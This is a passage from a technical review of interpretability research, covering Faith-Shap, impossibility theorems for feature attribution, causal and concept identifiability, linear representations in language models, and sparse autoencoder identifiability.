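Tsai and colleagues instead require faithfulness. For every set S, the scores of all the groups inside S, up to some maximum size, should add up to roughly v(S), and the scores should minimise a weighted sum of the squared errors. Exactly one index of this least-squares type satisfies all four axioms, and they call it Faith-Shap. The axioms alone do not determine a unique index, because the earlier Shapley-Taylor index also satisfies them but is not of the least-squares type.

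An example with 11 workers shows why one might prefer least squares. Each worker contributes 1 and every pair loses 0.2 to friction, but a worker alone produces nothing. A team of five produces 3, and all 11 together produce nothing. The Shapley-Taylor index gives zero to every worker and every pair. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to build the example.

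Tsai and colleagues set up BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and applied the index to its predictions on 15-word reviews. In "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair had an interaction score of +0.818. Estimating the pair scores to a fixed accuracy took about 890 model evaluations, compared with 2,800 for Shapley-Taylor and 4,000 for another index. Computing exact values takes 2^d evaluations for d features, which is 32,768 for 15 words and over a billion for 30.

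### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that satisfying attractive axioms doesn't make an attribution useful. Its main theorem covers any attribution that is complete and linear. Complete here means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on some baseline inputs, which is the efficiency axiom. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP, a popular way of applying the Shapley value to models, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

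Suppose a loan model uses only income, and its score is 0 at the baseline income of zero and 5 for an applicant who earns $50,000. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 5, the difference between the two scores. The attribution would be the same in a model whose score keeps rising beyond $50,000 and in one whose score peaked at $40,000 and is falling, even though a raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second.

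The theorem generalizes this to any rule that uses an attribution to tell apart two kinds of behaviour near an input, such as rising and falling. The rule's guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two kinds add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the region of interest, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are usually rich enough.

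This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might not behave that badly. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight datasets and tested whether attributions showed which way to change a feature, or whether the model was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and other local methods, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data but were also near chance on images.

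Of Ravikumar's four approaches, the theorem affects Faith-Shap most. With single features only, Faith-Shap is the Shapley value. Adding interactions doesn't help in the income example, because the dummy axiom gives zero to every group containing an unused feature, and efficiency then gives income the full 5 in both models. Infidelity is a measure rather than an attribution, so the theorem applies only to some of the attributions that minimise it, including the Shapley value but not the gradient. The theorem doesn't cover representer points, which score training examples, or the completeness score, which evaluates concepts across a whole dataset. It also doesn't cover Concept Gradient, which is local but whose scores need not sum to a fixed total. This doesn't guarantee that these methods work.

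*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, showing that standard attributions fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features, which supports moving beyond single features, though not Faith-Shap in particular.

### Tests on language models

The first obstacle to using interaction scores on language models is the amount of computation they require. According to *SPEX* (2025), attributions to single features scale to long inputs but miss interactions, while interaction indices work only for short inputs. One general framework from 2023 handles only up to about 20 features. *TT-FSI* (2026) reports that an existing exact program for Faith-Shap needs memory proportional to 4^d for d features, or about a trillion numbers for 20 words, and proposes a compressed representation to avoid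 this.

Single-feature attributions are practical to compute, but their results are weak. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) covers 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as combinations of a few learned features. It compares each feature's SHAP score with what happened when the experimenters changed that feature inside the model. SHAP scores from a linear classifier had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect, and scores from a small neural network had a correlation of 0.28. Neither set of scores correlated significantly with the direction of the effect, although the linear classifier's plain weights reached 0.41. This is roughly what one would expect from Bilodeau and colleagues' argument. In a linear classifier, a SHAP score is the weight times the feature's distance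 from its average, so its sign can flip while the effect of raising the feature stays the same.

Language models also make attributions harder to test. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), removing the source sentences that supposedly produced an output had a limited effect under every method, because a model can write plausible text from memory. A small effect might mean that the attribution picked the wrong sentences or that the model didn't need the right ones.

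In his papers, Ravikumar argues for formal criteria partly because explanations had mostly been judged by eye. Yeh and colleagues make this case in their work on infidelity, observing that most evaluations were subjective and calling for objective measures, but they concede that infidelity may not capture everything one wants. Bilodeau and colleagues want the criterion to start from the task. They argue that once the question is precise, running the model many times can beat an elaborate attribution. For ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

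The field has not settled on one criterion since. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that faithfulness is still measured in "several inequivalent ways". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition with two requirements. The attribution must predict the effects of a stated family of changes to the input, as low infidelity also requires, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in those ways. Under this definition, gradients fail the first requirement, and methods that delete or replace features fail the second. Because the second requirement concerns how the model was trained, a better explanation method can't satisfy it afterwards.

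## Identifying causal variables and concepts inside models

Yeh and colleagues' method for concept-based explanation searches a trained model for a set of directions that accounts for its predictions, but a quite different set could account for them equally well. In four papers from 2023 to 2026, Ravikumar and his co-authors studied when the hidden structure behind data is unique and what form it takes. They began with the causal variables that generate data and moved to the concepts that a trained network encodes.

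### Causal variables

Suppose a camera photographs several balls on a table. The pixels depend on the balls' coordinates in a complicated way, and the coordinates may influence one another. *Causal representation learning* is the problem of recovering from the pictures variables like these coordinates and the graph that links them. The pictures are modeled as X = f(Z), where X is the picture, Z is a list of d latent variables and f is an unknown *mixing function*.

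Without further information, the variables cannot be identified from the pictures. If Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables, so are (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2. With a suitable change to f, either pair produces the same pictures, so no number of pictures is enough to determine which pair generated them.

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, solve this with interventions, meaning extra datasets collected after something has changed one of the latent variables. They make four assumptions:

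- The mixing function is differentiable and never produces the same picture from two different settings of Z. Otherwise it can be as nonlinear as one likes.
- Each latent variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus Gaussian noise.
- Each intervention changes how one latent variable arises. It can alter the weights on the causes, or the mean or variance of the noise, but it can't add causes.
- Every latent variable is the target of at least one intervention.

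Nobody has to know which variable an intervention changed, or to photograph the same scene before and after.

The proof relies on the *precision matrix*, the inverse of the covariance matrix. In a model of this kind, it is a sum with one term per variable. Each term depends only on how its variable is generated, so intervening on one variable changes only that variable's term. Suppose Z₂ = Z₁ + noise, where Z₁ and the noise both have variance 1. The precision matrix has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). If an intervention cuts the variance of Z₁ to 1/4, the rows become (5, −1) and (−1, 1). The difference between the two matrices has one nonzero entry, a 3 in the top left corner.

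That difference affects the ratio of a picture's likelihood after the intervention to its likelihood before. Up to a constant, the logarithm of this ratio is −½ zᵀ(difference)z, which here is −1.5z₁². A classifier that has learned to tell the two collections of pictures apart estimates this logarithm, so its output shows the size of z₁ in every picture, however badly f has scrambled it.

In general, the difference has rank 1 if the target has no causes, and rank 1 or 2 if it has any. Buchholz and colleagues use this pattern to work down the causal order until they have determined f up to a linear map. They then use an earlier result for linear mixing to complete the proof.

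The type of intervention determines what one can recover. A *perfect* intervention cuts its target off from all its causes. If every intervention is perfect, the data determine the latent variables, the graph, the targets and f, except for the order and scale of the variables. If the interventions only change the weights on the causes, one can recover only which variables are ancestors of which. If every intervention changes only the noise in a variable that has causes, any graph fits the data.

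To apply the theory, Buchholz and colleagues train a neural network as the classifier and give its last layer the form of the log-likelihood formula. The NOTEARS function and an ℓ1 penalty encourage a sparse graph without loops. In simulations with ten latent variables and 100 observed ones, the estimated graphs had 1.6 errors on average, compared with 18.6 for an empty graph, and the estimated variables correlated with the true ones at 0.98. For pictures of ten balls, which have 20 latent coordinates, the graphs had 11 errors, compared with 37.2 for an empty graph, and the correlation was 0.89.

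These results are good, but the data were built to fit the assumptions almost exactly, and the number of latent variables was known. The interventions also shifted the target's mean, which the theorem doesn't require. Without a shift, the network often fails to find the best solution. In one such test with linear mixing, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.05 with the truth.

### From causes to concepts

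The theorem needs at least d interventions, and a better proof could not lower that number. For photographs or text, d might be in the thousands. In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to recover only the concepts that someone cares about, rather than every latent variable.

They had other reasons too. Perfect interventions are hard to arrange, and interventions may be impossible for some concepts, such as psychological traits. The true causal factors might also mean nothing to people, who keep inventing new concepts anyway, such as the mobile phone, a concept nobody had a hundred years ago.

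In their definition, a simple concept is a direction a in the latent space, and its value for a picture is a · z, where z is the picture's latent vector. If the concept is redness, equally red pictures lie on the same hyperplane. A compound concept, such as "small and dark red", combines several directions. The definition assumes that concepts are linear and drops the claim that they cause anything.

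Rajendran and colleagues use filtering instead of intervention, for example by starting with a large collection of pictures and keeping those that look dark red. They allow for noisy judgement by assuming that the chance of keeping a picture falls off like a bell curve as its redness moves away from the target. The latent variables in the original collection can have any distribution with a density, so the method doesn't need the Gaussian assumption of the 2023 paper.

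Recovering n simple concepts typically takes n + 2 datasets. For example, recovering one concept, redness r, takes three collections of pictures. One is unfiltered, and the other two are filtered for r near 8 and r near 2, each with a bell curve of width 1. Relative to the unfiltered pictures, the log-likelihood is −½(r − 8)² plus a constant in the second collection and −½(r − 2)² plus a constant in the third. Subtracting the third from the second cancels the squares and leaves 6r plus a constant, which determines redness up to scale and a shift. With n concepts, n + 1 filtered collections are enough to cancel the squares, and the unfiltered one brings the total to n + 2.

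So five concepts need seven datasets, even if the data have 1,000 latent variables, for which the older approach would have needed 1,000 interventions. But the filters have to vary enough. If every filter that selects for red objects also selects for large ones, and vice versa, no amount of data can separate the two concepts.

To test real models, Rajendran and colleagues used CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. A caption such as "a red flower" works a little like a filter. The researchers used two CLIP models of different design to embed computer-generated images of an object in a room, then found a direction for each property from labelled images. On new images, the object's shape and size and the scene's orientation each lined up well with a single direction. The colours lined up less clearly, perhaps because describing a colour takes at least two numbers. The orientation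 direction captured only the size of the angle, so it did not distinguish left from right.

The values from the two models were also roughly linear functions of each other, as the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, but CLIP's training doesn't match the theorem's setting, and Rajendran and colleagues say the theory does not explain CLIP's behaviour. Because they used labels to find the directions, the experiment tests whether concepts are linear much more than whether filtered data can recover them.

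### Where linearity might come from

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks encode concepts as directions. The evidence for it was mostly empirical, and Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues tried to explain how such representations arise in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024). They model concepts as binary variables in a Markov random field. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open, and each combination of concepts has its own next word. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

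A language model gives each context x a vector f(x) and each possible next word y a vector g(y), and makes the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). It follows that

f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)) = log [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)].

Gender is linear if g(king) − g(queen) points in the same direction as g(man) − g(woman), and likewise for every other pair of words that differ only in gender.

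Matching log-odds are one way to get this. Suppose that 10% of the people mentioned in a body of text are royal, 60% are male, and the two properties are independent. After a neutral context such as "I met a", the probabilities are 0.06 for "king", 0.04 for "queen", 0.54 for "man" and 0.36 for "woman". Both male-to-female ratios are 1.5, so both difference vectors have the same product with f(x), log 1.5, or about 0.41. If this holds for every context that leaves gender open, the two vectors agree in all the directions that those contexts span. The argument works only if the ratios match. If kings outnumbered queens nine to one, the product for that pair would be about 2.2. The argument also doesn't cover contexts that settle gender, where one word in each pair should have probability zero and the log-odds are infinite.

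The other route uses exactly those contexts. An exponential never reaches zero, so training keeps lengthening the difference vectors, and over time the contexts determine their direction. Suppose that a context that settles gender as male has the vector (1, 0), one that settles it as female has (0, −1), and both stay fixed. Let g(king) − g(queen) start at (3, 0) and g(man) − g(woman) at (0, 3), so that they are at right angles. Under the exponential loss that Jiang and colleagues study, each coordinate grows roughly as the logarithm of training time. After 1,000 units of time, the vectors are (6.93, 6.91) and (6.91, 6.93), and they point in almost the same direction. This tendency of gradient descent to favour one solution among many is called its *implicit bias*.

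Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified part of the training problem, in which each context determines a single concept. Under a further assumption about the starting vectors, the difference between the two context vectors also ends up pointing in the same direction.

They then trained small models on three to seven concepts with random graphs and random probabilities, so there was no particular reason for the log-odds to match. The difference vectors for a given concept still had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The second route therefore seems to matter more, at least in simulation. Vectors for different concepts were nearly at right angles, even when the concepts depended on each other.

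Jiang and colleagues used LLaMA-2, released in 2023, for their tests on a real language model. They took sentences in both French and Spanish, averaged the difference between the two versions' context vectors, and compared this average with the word-vector differences for 27 concepts. It aligned best with the matching language concepts. The similarities were well below those in the simulations, which the researchers attributed partly to the complexity of language and partly to concepts that need more than one dimension.

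The assumption that every combination of concepts has its own word can't be literally true. LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can cover every combination of at most 14 binary concepts. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and in simulations with many combinations missing, the representations stayed roughly linear.

Their explanation also complicates the search for identifiability. The theorems on interventions and filtering are about which models fit the data, but in the gradient-descent argument, many sets of vectors would fit about equally well, and the training algorithm selects a linear one. Jiang and colleagues likewise argue, in discussing causal representation learning, that a purely statistical account of large models may be incomplete because it ignores the effects of optimisation.

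### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, researchers still have to find them, usually without labels. The most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from a 2025 finding by other researchers that two autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds can learn very different features. Steering a model by amplifying a concept may therefore change the activations in a way that depends on the seed.

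Squires and Ravikumar treat concept extraction as identifying a generative model, which consists of a distribution over concepts and a process that turns concepts into observed features. Their simplest example has two such models, which can be illustrated with a medical test. In the first model, three quarters of patients are ill, and the test comes back positive for two thirds of the ill patients and none of the healthy ones. In the second, half of the patients are ill and the test is perfect. Half of all tests are positive in both models.

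| | Ill | Positive tests | Chance that a patient with a negative test is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable test | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect test | 50% | 50% | 0% |

A million more test results would not help to choose between these models, yet a negative test means something different under each. The first attributes part of the variation to measurement error, while the second attributes all of it to real differences between patients. Similarly, two concept extractors can account perfectly for a network's activations and still identify different concepts.

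Under the paper's main theorem, concepts are identifiable if the only transformations that both their assumed distribution and the assumed mixing process allow are harmless ones, such as reordering. The theorem requires all the mixing processes under consideration to add randomness in the same way, which rules out the medical example.

This covers several classical results. For instance, linear mixing allows any invertible linear transformation of the concepts. Requiring the concepts to be independent with variance 1 leaves only rotations and reflections, including the one that made the two pairs of normal variables indistinguishable. If at most one concept is Gaussian, the only transformations left are harmless ones that reorder the concepts or flip their signs.

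A classical result about dictionaries is relevant to sparse autoencoders. Suppose each activation vector is z = Gc, where the columns of G are the features and c has at most s nonzero entries. The features are identifiable up to order and scale if the *spark* of G, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, is above 2s.

Part of the reason is that two different codes c and c′, each with at most s nonzero entries, cannot give the same activations. If they did, G(c − c′) would be zero. Since c − c′ has at most 2s nonzero entries, some set of at most 2s columns would then be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out. For example, the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have spark 3. There is no ambiguity when only one feature is active at a time, but if two can be active, the activation (1, 1) could come from the third feature alone or the first two together.

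The usual class of sparse autoencoders has a linear decoder and sparse codes but no condition on the spark, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking the spark after training. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, but lower bounds are easier to compute. The standard one is 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two features. This bound quickly becomes too weak to be useful as μ grows. If even one pair of features has a similarity of 0.5, it guarantees only a spark of at least 3, which is enough for one active feature at a time, while autoencoders for language models usually have dozens.

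Even a dictionary that passes is unique only among dictionaries that meet the same condition. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, activations that are exact sparse combinations, and a concept distribution in which every set of up to s features can occur together. The last assumption seems doubtful for language, where some concepts exclude each other. Squires and Ravikumar list as an open problem the case where no model in the class is exactly right.

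Other researchers also want such guarantees. Squires and Ravikumar cite a 2025 position paper in which Song and colleagues call on interpretability researchers to prioritise feature consistency in sparse autoencoders, and a paper from the same year in which Méloux and colleagues ask whether mechanistic interpretability is identifiable. Consistency is easier to check, since one can train several autoencoders and compare them, but it is weaker evidence. A method might return the same features every time only because it always picks the same solution from several that fit equally well. Identifiability rules this out, since it means that no other solution fits equally well.

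### Associative memory and alignment

Ravikumar argued for this research in his talk *Latent Concepts in Large Language Models* at Cambridge on 10 June 2025 (Ravikumar, 2025). In the abstract, he describes latent concept models as a bridge from representation learning to interpretability and alignment, and as a promising path to "safer, more controllable, and more trustworthy AI". He also describes language models as associative memories, "retrieving outputs based on latent similarity rather than logical inference".

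The second claim draws on *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), which showed that true but distracting sentences can change a model's answer. GPT-2 completed "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but answered "Chicago" when the prompt first stated that the tower is *not* in Chicago. The effect also appeared across a dataset of 21,919 factual prompts. Adding "Do not think of Guam" before a question whose wrong answer was Guam made the model more likely to rank the wrong answer above the right one, and repeating the sentence strengthened the effect. Simple copying can't fully explain this, because a related word such as "France" could push a model towards "French".

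To study the mechanism, Jiang and colleagues built an artificial task in which the words in a context share hidden properties with the correct answer. A one-layer transformer solved it by using attention to gather the clues and its value matrix, another set of weights, to look up the answer. This result makes associative memory a plausible account of how small models recall facts, but it is much weaker evidence that language models in general rely on association rather than logical inference. The models they tested, GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2, are old and small by current standards, and even among these, misleading the larger or instruction-tuned ones took more elaborate prompts.

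The most direct evidence on control is an experiment on truthfulness. An earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention, adds a fixed vector to a language model's activations to make its answers more truthful. If a concept can span several dimensions, a matrix should do better than a single vector because it can adjust the change to the current activations. Rajendran and colleagues tried a matrix on LLaMA and report that it improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.
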